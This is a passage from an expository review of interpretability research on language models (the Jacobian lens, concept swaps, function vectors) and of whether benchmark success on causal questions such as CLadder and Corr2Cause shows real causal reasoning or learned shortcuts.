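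The formula also lets researchers edit one part of a structure. In "The spy helped the clever poet", they can subtract the vector for "clever" as an adjective of the object and add the one for "clever" as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as if the spy were clever. Similarly, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the predicted output 90 percent of the time on average. Editing a single token's hidden states was usually enough to replace a word or number, but worked much less well for moving it to another role, so information about structure seems to be spread over later tokens too.

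GPT-OSS might have stored a separate vector for every pairing, such as "cats as subject", without any general way of combining words and roles. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some pairings out when fitting the formula. If an input contains n of these unseen pairings, randomly matching the remaining items to the remaining roles would be right 1/n! of the time, or one time in six for three items. With larger numbers of unseen pairings, the fitted formula did substantially better than this in five of the six tasks, all but arithmetic. This is good evidence that the model's representations follow a general scheme. It isn't evidence that the model can handle combinations that are new to it, which neural networks often fail to do, because the researchers withheld the pairings only from the formula.

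### Relations apart from their content

A binding tag connects two things in one text, but a relation such as "opposite of" holds between many pairs. A model could represent that relation separately from any particular pair.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found representations of abstract relations in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a language model can infer the relation from the examples and write "late". The attention step in each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and move different information. Todd and colleagues searched for the heads whose outputs best restored the right answer when patched into a prompt with scrambled examples. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same relation, then added up the averages. When they inserted the resulting vector into a run on "fast:" with no examples,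 the model often wrote "slow".

The same vector produces different answers for different words, so it can't simply contain the answer. Later layers use it to determine which relation to apply. But the training data contains many pairs of opposites, so the vector may only activate an operation that the model has already learned.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested rules that apply to arbitrary tokens, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. An invented example is

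dax wug dax

tiv mep tiv

lop zun ?

The rule is ABA, so the answer is "lop". Under the rule ABB it would be "zun". No association between these particular tokens can help, because the model has to notice which positions repeat. Yang and colleagues describe three stages in Llama 3 70B:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the tokens in each line and represent them as A or B, according to which ones match.
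2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the pattern of As and Bs in the earlier lines to predict that an A comes next.
3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the token that stands for A in the current line, and the model writes "lop".

They identified the heads by patching outputs between prompts that differed in the rule or in the tokens. If a head carries the variable A rather than the word "lop", moving its output into a prompt with different tokens should change which position the model copies, without making it write "lop". The patches had the predicted effects. However, the rules are very simple and concern only whether tokens are the same or different.

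### The Jacobian lens

If a model answers a question in two steps without writing out the first, the result of that first step should appear in its hidden states. Anthropic's work on the capital of Texas found such a step, but it required an auxiliary network and a lot of analysis for each prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a method that takes less work, the Jacobian lens, and applied it to several of Anthropic's Claude models.

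It improves on an older method called the logit lens, which takes a hidden state from an earlier layer and applies the model's final scoring step to it directly. The logit lens works well in late layers but often gives gibberish in earlier ones, because the model encodes information differently there. The Jacobian lens first converts the hidden state into the format of the final layer. To find the conversion for a given layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the hidden state h at position t would change the final layer's state at t and at every later position t′. They then average over positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

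J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the vector, and W and softmax convert it to token probabilities, as in the model's usual last step. If hidden states were single numbers, and raising h by 0.1 raised the final state by 0.2 in one passage and by 0.4 in another, the slopes would be 2 and 4, and J would be their average, 3. In a real model, J is a matrix with thousands of rows and columns.

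A hidden state can make a word more likely in one passage for reasons peculiar to that passage. Averaging over many contexts leaves the words that the hidden state tends to make the model write, immediately or later. Researchers don't train the lens on labelled examples, so unlike a probe, it can't learn the task from labels.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers gave "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Claude Opus 4.5 ranked the results in the order one would calculate them, with 21 first, 42 about 8 percent of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the last few layers. The tuned lens, a similar readout trained to match the model's final prediction, tends to skip such steps and give the answer.

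### Changing a silent step

The lens assigns each token a vector, so researchers can exchange one concept for another inside a hidden state. They put the vectors for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix V, calculate how much of each the hidden state contains, and swap the two amounts:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c swapped − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, calculates how much of each vector h contains. If h contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", h′ contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the rest of h stays the same. After this swap, Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8.

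Gurnee and colleagues tested models on 50 factual questions that each involve one unstated intermediate step, replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that fit the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept ("spider" for "ant") took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer ("8" for "6"), which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. If the vector for "spider" already contained some of "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

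They also built vectors for the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split each vector into a combination of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the original vector's variance, but it had most of the effect on the answers to 90 questions:

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap (%) |
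|---|---|
| The lens vectors for the two concepts | 60 |
| The lens part of the averaged vectors | 61 |
| The remainder | 28 |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens part held at its original value | 6 |

Most of what an averaged vector contains can therefore have little effect on the answer. This may be one reason why the probe directions Xun tested in Pythia worked so poorly for steering, even though they were very good for reading.

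### One concept, several questions

If the model has a general representation of France, questions about its capital, language and continent should all draw on it. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, from the representation of France to that of China, on prompts about each of these, and the answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that the answer to a question about currency also changed, to yuan. Anthropic argues that if the model had stored a separate copy of the country for each question, the edit would have changed at most one answer.

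France is one of the cases where the swap worked best. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words, and tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Because these prompts name the concept and the researchers made the swap at every position, the intervention resembles changing a word in the question. The test shows that several computations can use one representation, whereas the spider experiment also shows that the model had inferred something the prompt didn't state.

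### What the model does without these representations

The researchers also erased the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply prevent it from writing its answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step, but hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results in its hidden states.

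Erasing ten directions at every position can easily produce hidden states that the model never reaches normally, and harder tasks may just be more sensitive to such damage. Gurnee and colleagues avoided much of this problem with a more targeted experiment. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states of the question that followed. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The results were similar across eight passages.

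The model must therefore also represent the language in some form that the swap doesn't affect. Line length is an even clearer example. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke its lines at about the right column, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement didn't change where it broke its lines. A concept's absence from the lens is thus poor evidence that the model doesn't represent or use it.

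### Limits of the lens

The lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly identify a concept whose name takes several tokens. "Photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that averages hidden states from passages leading up to a chosen word. They used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven and to change a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But the extension needs a list of words in advance and, like the tuned lens, sometimes gives the final answer instead of an intermediate step.

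Readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense. Even in the layers where the lens works best, its active vectors account for less than 10 percent of the variance in hidden states. The researchers think the lens gives an approximate and incomplete picture of the representations the model uses for flexible reasoning, and they can't predict which tasks will depend on what it shows.

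About 25 lens vectors are typically active at once in these layers. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, warn that this may overstate the number of separate concepts, because several tokens can describe one object or scene. Later tests support this warning. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens already gave "whale", "fish" and "ocean". With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. A word in the readout may therefore reflect a general topic rather than that particular thing. The commentary also notes that these concepts share their units with everything else the model represents. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicates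 some of the findings on an open-weight model.

The lens also lists concepts without the relations between them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear, but the list doesn't show that eight is the number of legs the spider has. Similarly, a list of events couldn't show which one the model represents as the cause of the others.

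## Do correct answers to causal questions show causal reasoning?

The most direct way to test whether a model can tell causes from effects is to ask it. Since 2023, researchers have asked language models many thousands of causal questions, and the best models now answer most of them correctly. Some of these questions require causal reasoning, but a model can answer others by recalling a fact or comparing two numbers.

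### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of questions. Association questions are about which things go together, intervention questions are about what happens if someone changes one of them, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

Countries that eat more chocolate per head really do have more Nobel laureates per head. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, use a simple model in which wealth explains this. Whether a country is rich depends on a coin toss. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if a second coin lands heads, and has many laureates if a third one does. Poor countries have neither. Out of eight typical countries:

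| Number of countries | Rich | Much chocolate | Many laureates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | no | no | no |

Two countries eat a lot of chocolate, and one of them has many laureates. If someone made all eight eat a lot of chocolate, still only two would have many laureates. Pearl writes "do" for a value that someone sets from outside:

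P(many laureates | much chocolate) = 1/2

P(many laureates | do(much chocolate)) = 2/8 = 1/4

One counterfactual is that the country in the first row would certainly still have many laureates if its people had eaten little chocolate, because it is rich and its third coin landed heads.

In a second world, chocolate does produce laureates. A quarter of countries eat a lot of it, and half of these have many laureates, compared with a sixth of the others. The observed figures for chocolate and laureates are the same as before, but the probability of many laureates under do(much chocolate) is now 1/2. The observed figures alone therefore can't distinguish the two worlds. More generally, the causal hierarchy theorem states that observations don't determine the effects of interventions without added causal assumptions. If training on text amounts to passive observation, a language model would seem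 to be limited to the level of association.

### Causal parrots

Language models nevertheless do well on pairwise causal discovery, the task of identifying which of two variables causes the other. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues reported high accuracy on a standard collection of 108 pairs, such as altitude and temperature. Conventional methods infer the causal direction from measurements. *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (2024) points out that language models can also use the variables' names. In the 2023 test, they received only the names.

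Zečević and colleagues argue that such results do not show causal inference. A physicist can establish from measurements that altitude affects temperature, but a language model can read this in an encyclopedia. Text contains the causal assumptions that measurements lack, so a model trained on it can answer causal questions despite the theorem. If it has read that wealth explains both chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes, it can conclude that eating more chocolate would not lead to more prizes. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the answer was in its training data and repeating it reduced the training error. They concede that this is nearly impossible to prove, because someone would have to find the relevant statements in the training data.

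For pairwise discovery, it is hard to find a better explanation than this one. The labels are also imperfect. One pair is made up of the week when a cow's milk was measured and the milk's protein content, and the collection's creators don't guarantee that every label is right. *ACCESS* (2025) found only modest accuracy on pairs of everyday events, which are less like textbook examples, but the best model it tested was the small GPT-4o-mini.

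The conjecture fits less well with how models answered Zečević and colleagues' own questions about invented things. They told models, for example, that one made-up thing causes a second and the second causes a third, using names such as "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", and asked whether the first causes the third. GPT-4 answered all six of these questions correctly, while GPT-3 answered none. GPT-4 also got all 20 questions about chains of lettered variables right, compared with nine for GPT-3. Zečević and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had seen some of their questions, because an earlier version of the paper was online before GPT-4 was trained.

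GPT-4 probably wasn't repeating a fact it already knew about Quabs. It may have learned the sentence pattern "if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z" and filled in new names. Applying a general rule to new terms is still an inference, though a very simple one. The important question is then how complicated the rules can become before the model fails.

### From correlations to causes

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a harder test, Corr2Cause. Each of its roughly 208,000 items describes the correlations among two to six lettered variables and proposes a causal relation. The model has to say whether the relation follows from the correlations, assuming there are no hidden variables.

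Suppose A and C each correlate with B but are independent of each other. The only graph that fits is

A → B ← C

so "A directly causes B" follows. Now suppose that A and C do correlate, but become independent once we know B. Three graphs fit:

A → B → C

A ← B ← C

A ← B → C

The claim is true in only one of these graphs, so it doesn't follow from the correlations. Graphs that imply the same correlations form a Markov equivalence class, and an item counts as valid only if the claimed relation holds in every graph in the class.

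About 85 percent of the test items are invalid, so a model that always answered "invalid" would be 85 percent accurate. Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items the model calls valid that are valid) and recall (the share of valid items it finds). A model that always answers "invalid" has an F1 of 0. GPT-4 had a precision of 20.9 percent and a recall of 47.7 percent, which gives an F1 of 29.1 percent.

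| Model | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.4 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 29.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on Corr2Cause | 94.7 |
| The same model, with paraphrased claims | 55.5 |
| The same model, with renamed variables | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025, one prompt | 64.6 |
| o3-mini, 2025, one prompt | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025, four prompts | 79.8 |
| o3-mini, 2025, four prompts | 83.8 |

RoBERTa-Large, an older and much smaller model, scored very well on the task after training on it. But its score fell sharply when Jin and colleagues reworded the claims or renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. Neither change affects the reasoning required, so the model must have relied heavily on the wording.

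The 2025 results come from *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025). The paper tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, using prompts that named the steps of a standard method called the PC algorithm. The algorithm links every pair of correlated variables, removes the link between any pair that becomes independent given other variables, and then works out the direction of as many links as possible. When each step had its own prompt, o3-mini was nearly perfect at identifying the links and made most of its mistakes when judging the claim against the finished graph.

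These models received no extra training on the task, but the prompts told them which method to use. The results are good evidence that the models could carry out a causal algorithm, but weaker evidence that they would have come up with it unprompted. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar leave to future work whether the results hold on other datasets. Both models are now well behind the best available, so their scores don't show the limit of what language models can do.

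### Calculating with a causal graph

CLadder, also from 2023, covers all three of Pearl's levels. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains that each item starts from a causal graph of yes-or-no variables. A program calculates the answer to a causal question about the graph, and a template turns everything into a short story with probabilities. The story contains all the information needed, so *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes CLadder as a measure of how accurately models execute causal reasoning. CLadder's creators concluded that language models might still be far from reasoning reliably about causes.

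Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. Guessing would give about 50 percent:

| Model | Direct answer (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5 | – |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 93.5 |

Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. Many questions about the average effect of a treatment give the probability of the outcome without the treatment, then with it. Comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" nearly always gives the right answer. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, scored 86.8 percent using features such as the length of the question, its first two probabilities and the presence of certain words.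 Four small language models scored between 52 and 64 percent at first, but above 94 percent after training on 16,000 CLadder examples.

The researchers also removed the description of the graph and the background conditions, which lowered the scores of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. The answer can't be calculated without the probabilities, yet when those were missing the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Some answers depended on trivial details. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost never did after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that models learned CLadder's quirks in training, since copies of it are all over the internet.

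The deletions are weaker evidence than they seem. If two probabilities are usually enough to determine the answer, removing the graph will barely lower a model's accuracy, whether or not the model uses the graph when it is available. A sensible person who had to answer an incomplete question would also guess from the remaining information, and would often be right.

The results for individual question types also don't fit well with the idea that models have learned CLadder's quirks, at least for reasoning models. In questions about collider bias, a distortion that arises from selecting cases by a common effect, the answer depends only on whether the question says "affect" or "not affect". The random forest got 100 percent on these. A model that had learned the quirks should also do best on them, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7 percent with reasoning and GPT-5.2 only 58.6, although GPT-5.5 reached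 94.5. On deterministic counterfactuals, where fixed rules decide what would have happened, the random forest scored 48.6 percent, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.0 and 93.4 with reasoning. The shortcuts found so far can't explain these scores, though a subtler one could still exist.

Clarke and colleagues' strongest evidence against a general ability comes from CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. All eleven language models they tested without CLadder training scored between 48.6 and 52.2 percent, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. The random forest scored 79.1 percent. A model with 3 billion parameters and the strongest commercial models did equally badly, which is strange, especially since the commercial models answer very similar questions well in CLadder. This may be partly because the prompt required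 a one-word answer, or because of how the models interpreted the questions.

Newer models also do better on more practical tasks. On one set of problems in *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in AI agents that do data science, GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for GPT-5.5.

### Which tests rule out parroting?

A good test makes the remembered answer unavailable or wrong. The designs differ in what they exclude:

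| Design | What it rules out | What could still give the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar variables | Very little | Recalling a fact |
| Invented variables | Recalling a fact about them | Familiar sentence patterns |
| Premises against common sense | Answering from general knowledge | Familiar sentence patterns |
| Rewording or renaming | Dependence on particular words | Patterns in the numbers |
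| New questions from a public generator | Memorised answers | The generator's quirks |
| New questions from a secret generator | Quirks learned from earlier examples | Clues within each question |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 95.2 percent on CLadder questions whose premises contradict common sense and 94.1 percent on questions with nonsense words. It can't have got most of these answers by recalling facts about the real world. But the result doesn't rule out every shortcut, because CLadder's regularities remain when its variables change. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping the generator secret or, failing that, comparing language models with a simple model trained on the same public data.

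Researchers can also choose problems in which an obvious rule gives the wrong answer. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a case like this:

C → D → E

A → B → E, unless C occurs

In one causal diagram, events A, C and E all occur, and most people would say that C caused E. But without C, A would have produced E through B. The rule that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened therefore fails here. The models had to name the causes in 25 such diagrams without writing out their reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got 14 completely right, and o3-mini got 2. The test is small, and its answer key follows one proposed definition of a cause, so some of the errors may come from applying a different definition.

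### Learning to experiment by watching

Models could also overcome the limits of observation by learning how to find causes. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to predict the next action of an expert that experimented on systems of five variables, A to E. The expert set each variable in turn and observed what changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The transformer itself never acted during training.

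D never affected E in the training systems, even indirectly, but in the test systems E depended most strongly on a path through D. In the test, the transformer ran its own experiments and achieved close to the best possible results. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest E or relying on correlations. It had learned a procedure for discovering which variables matter and could apply it to a causal link absent from its training data. It still had to intervene during the test, because observation alone wasn't enough.

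Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-token prediction. In a text game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and picking the odd one out earned a reward for only one of these properties. Chinchilla could alter an object to test a guess, and then had to use the results to choose between new objects. Its prompt contained four worked examples, which covered only two of the three properties. It could generalise to the third only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

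Language models are trained passively, but their training text includes the results of interventions as well as observations. When a newspaper reports a trial in which researchers gave chocolate to half the participants, its readers learn the result of an intervention they didn't perform. The internet is full of such reports, along with accounts of how people fixed programs or machines by changing one thing at a time. The causal hierarchy theorem applies to a learner that has only observations and no causal assumptions, so it doesn't apply to a language model trained on this text.

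But this doesn't show that language models do acquire general causal strategies from text. The transformer was trained on near-perfect experiments on small systems without feedback loops, while internet accounts of experiments are patchy and often wrong. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to work better in general. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the outcomes of the experiments it proposed. The model was given the causal graph and had to choose experiments that revealed how, and how strongly, each variable affected the next. Its median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard statistical method with the same number of experiments. Without being instructed to, the model learned to focus its experiments on the causes of variables with several causes, a strategy supported by theory.

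### From answers to hidden states

Success on new problems with unfamiliar names and surprising premises is good evidence that a system can use the causal structure in its input, but much weaker evidence about what the network's hidden states represent. A reasoning model can write out the graph, remove a link, and use that text in later steps, so its hidden states may never hold more than a small part of the problem at once. Direct answers exclude these written steps, but on CLadder, shortcuts can most easily explain the direct-answer scores.

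The chocolate example shows how a well-chosen question can distinguish two internal procedures. Half the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many Nobel laureates, compared with a sixth of the rest. A model that only compares these figures will say that chocolate helps, while a model that takes wealth into account will say that it doesn't. When nothing else affects both variables, the two procedures give the same answer, so no number of such questions can distinguish them. A correct answer to a well-chosen question rules out one shortcut, but nobody has a complete list of shortcuts. Some theorems derive a causal model from sufficiently robust behaviour, but only under strong assumptions.

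Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because a model may represent the right answer but fail to give it. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used CLadder questions whose premises contradict common sense. They could read the correct answer from the hidden states of models whose yes-or-no answers were no better than guesses.

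## Do hidden states carry causal structure that the answers do not show?

Ding and Zhang call it causal tongue-tie when a model encodes the right answer to a causal question but doesn't give it. They looked for it using CLadder stories, including one in which smoking prevents lung cancer.

### A probe that outperforms the model

For each story, Ding and Zhang asked a forward question, whether the story's cause produces its effect, and a reversed question, whether the effect produces the cause. The two questions have opposite correct answers. They trained a linear probe to predict the correct answer from the hidden state at the prompt's last token, using only stories that agree with common sense. They then froze the probe and tested it on 80 stories that don't. A probe that relied on facts about the real world should do badly on these.

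| Model | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of Yes/No answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.969 | 0.350 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.994 | 0.500 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.994 | 0.525 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.981 | 0.487 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 0.975 | 0.475 |

Three other sizes of Qwen2.5 gave similar results. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer the story supports but rely on common sense when they reply. *Caliper* (2026) also found that familiar words affect accuracy on CLadder, especially in stories where people have strong expectations, and that the effect disappears on nonsense items.

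However, the probe scores and answer scores don't seem to come from the same questions. Every probe score is a multiple of 1/160 (0.969 is 155 out of 160), which fits 80 forward and 80 reversed questions. Every answer score is a multiple of 1/80, and "Yes" is correct for 47.5 percent of those 80 questions, so they are apparently CLadder's original ones. A model could easily recognise whether a question is forward or reversed and still fail to work out whether a treatment helps.

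The wording may also reveal the probe's label. If a story mentions smoking before cancer, a question that names them in the same order is probably the forward one. Matching the order would work equally well whether or not the story agrees with common sense. It would also explain why a model with only half a billion parameters did so well, and why the probe already scored 0.988 on ordinary stories after layer 4 of the 7-billion-parameter model. Ding and Zhang concede that the label is partly confounded with the question's format.

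Their shuffled-label control can't detect this shortcut. It gave each cause-effect pair a random label, which the forward and reversed questions shared. Probes scored about 0.64 to 0.69 on these labels, about 0.3 lower than on the real ones, which makes them look selective. But a probe that detects only word order would look selective too, because word order doesn't help predict a label that both questions share.

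### Erasing, pushing and copying the answer

Ding and Zhang then altered hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B. They subtracted the hidden states for reversed questions from those for forward ones and found the main direction along which the pairs differed. To measure how much the model's output differed between the two questions, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

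where p and q are the next-token probabilities after each question. D is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Over 30 pairs it averaged 0.172, roughly what we would get if "Yes" had a probability of 80 percent after one question and 52 percent after the other. Erasing the direction lowered D by 96 percent, while erasing a random direction hardly changed it.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they erased the direction at the last layer, where the hidden state alone determines the next token. A direction along which paired states differ at that layer probably contains much of what makes the outputs differ, whether or not it concerns causes. They also tried LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe could use to predict the label. It lowered D by only 22 percent, which counts against the idea that the information the probe uses produces the difference.

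A further control used the corresponding direction derived from nonsense stories. The researchers expected this direction to be uninformative, but erasing it lowered D by 32 percent. However, nonsense stories still state what causes what, so they should have yielded much the same direction if the original one represented causation in general.

Pushing hidden states along the direction barely changed accuracy on the 80 stories, which stayed between 0.487 and 0.512. Accuracy alone could hide an effect, because the correct answers are split almost evenly between "Yes" and "No", so pushing every state the same way could correct some answers and spoil others. But the share of "Yes" answers barely moved either, from 67.5 percent to at most 71.3 percent. This doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. In *Belief or Circuitry* (2026), a study of graphs that language models infer from their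 prompts, steering with a single direction also had less effect than copying a whole hidden state.

Copying a whole state did change the answers. Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong and replaced the final hidden state for each with one from a commonsense question that the model had got right. The two questions nearly always had the same type of causal graph. This corrected 24 answers, or 57 percent. Using a state from a random question corrected 13, and adding the average difference between the states corrected 8.

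But copying the last token's state at the last layer makes the model give the other question's answer. The 24 successes show only that this answer happened to be right 24 times, and tossing a coin would give about 21. Random donors probably did worse because the model answers "Yes" too often. Most of its errors therefore needed correcting to "No", which a random donor seldom provided. The experiment would give the same result if the model represented no causes. Copying the state at a middle layer would be more informative, because later layers could still draw on the original story.

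### How far the wording controls go

Ding and Zhang also wrote six sets of 24 questions to separate direct causes from common causes, mere correlations and misleading uses of the word "cause". Like the two chocolate worlds, two of the sets describe the same observed figures and differ only in what happens after an intervention. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe classified every question correctly, a result that word association alone can't easily explain.

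The model's own answers were also all correct, so the probe found nothing that the answers did not show on the questions that best test for causal structure. The probe read layer 48, the model's last, so it may have picked up the answer the model was about to give. When the researchers left both sets with matched figures out of the probe's training, it got only 2 of 24 direct causes right, while the model still got all 24. On an earlier set of questions, the probe had accepted a common cause as a direct one in all 20 cases, which the researchers attribute to ambiguous templates.

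Probes trained and tested on the same wording of the questions scored at least 0.96 for each of five wordings, one of them Chinese. Probes trained on one wording and tested on another averaged only 0.67, and several did no better than chance. A probe trained on CLadder did transfer to the nonsense questions in CounterBench, scoring 0.84 and 0.91 on two subsets, but only at a layer chosen after these results were known. At the layer used for other tests, it scored 0.51 and 0.61.

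Asking the question differently gives better evidence that the models contain the information. Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct arrow between two options in 98.8 percent of cases, but answered "Yes" to "Did this cause that?" in only 26.3 percent, although "Yes" was always correct. The correct arrow was apparently always option A, which would help a model that tends to choose A. But Qwen scored below 40 percent on a different question whose correct answer was also A, so it didn't choose A every time. The choice between arrows also assumes that one thing causes the other, so a model can choose correctly even if it assigns a low probability to any causal link between them.

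The models therefore probably represent what a story presents as the cause. There is much weaker evidence that they compute a causal answer and then fail to give it.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in medicine. Qwen2.5-7B recognised only 45 percent of 144 dangerous cases, but a linear probe ranked a random dangerous case above a random harmless one 98.2 percent of the time (an AUROC of 0.982). However, 132 of the dangerous cases came from the 200 that a physician had written and 12 from 200 real patient messages, so a probe that only told the two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Steering corrected at most 24 percent of the missed cases.

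*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) has a better design for separating what a model encodes from what it uses. Its prompts are random walks on a graph whose points are named after fruits. The names change places between examples, so a fruit's name doesn't reveal its position. A probe measures whether the hidden states contain the graph, and a separate task, such as naming the fruit two steps to the right, measures whether the model can use it. As the title indicates, worked examples help models use the graph. However, the graph represents which fruits are next to each other, not causal relations.

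### Giving the probe a different world

Control tasks are one way to separate what a probe learned from what the language model learned. Jin and Rinard (2024) proposed another in *Latent Causal Probing*, for cases where researchers know the causal process behind the text.

Researchers trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on a million short programs that move a robot around a grid of 8 by 8 squares. Each training text gave the robot's starting grid, its final grid and then 6 to 10 commands, such as "move" or "turn left". The grids in between never appeared in the text. Each command and the grid before it determine the next grid, so these hidden grids are causal variables in the process that produced the text.

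A probe could predict the robot's position and direction from the transformer's hidden states. But the hidden states might contain only the list of commands, and the probe might have learned to calculate the position and direction from them. To check, Jin and Rinard invented a world in which the commands have different meanings: "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward, and "move" turns it right. They trained a second probe on the same hidden states, with labels from this altered world. The two probes should do equally well if the hidden states contain only the commands, but the probe with the real labels should do better if the transformer has already computed the robot's position and direction.

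Write acc(A, B) for the probe's accuracy when the language model learned from world A and the probe's labels come from world B. With M for the real world and M′ for the altered one, the effect of the language model's training is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

Measuring this directly would require training a second language model. The cheaper comparison is

acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

The altered world only swaps the meanings of the commands, so neither world is harder to learn. Jin and Rinard prove that the easier-to-compute difference can't exceed the true effect. A positive result therefore shows that the language model contributed something.

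For grids after 6 to 10 commands, which could appear in training as final grids, the largest probe was about 51 percent accurate, 15 points better than with altered labels. For shorter and longer programs, whose final grids never appeared in training, it was about 58 percent accurate, but only 7 points better than with altered labels. The probe was therefore more accurate where there was less evidence that the transformer had worked out the robot's state.

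The result depends on the choice of altered world. Exchanging only "turn left" and "turn right" produced a difference of about zero, because the robot usually followed a mirror image of its real path and the labels were too similar. A zero result therefore doesn't show that the language model learned nothing.

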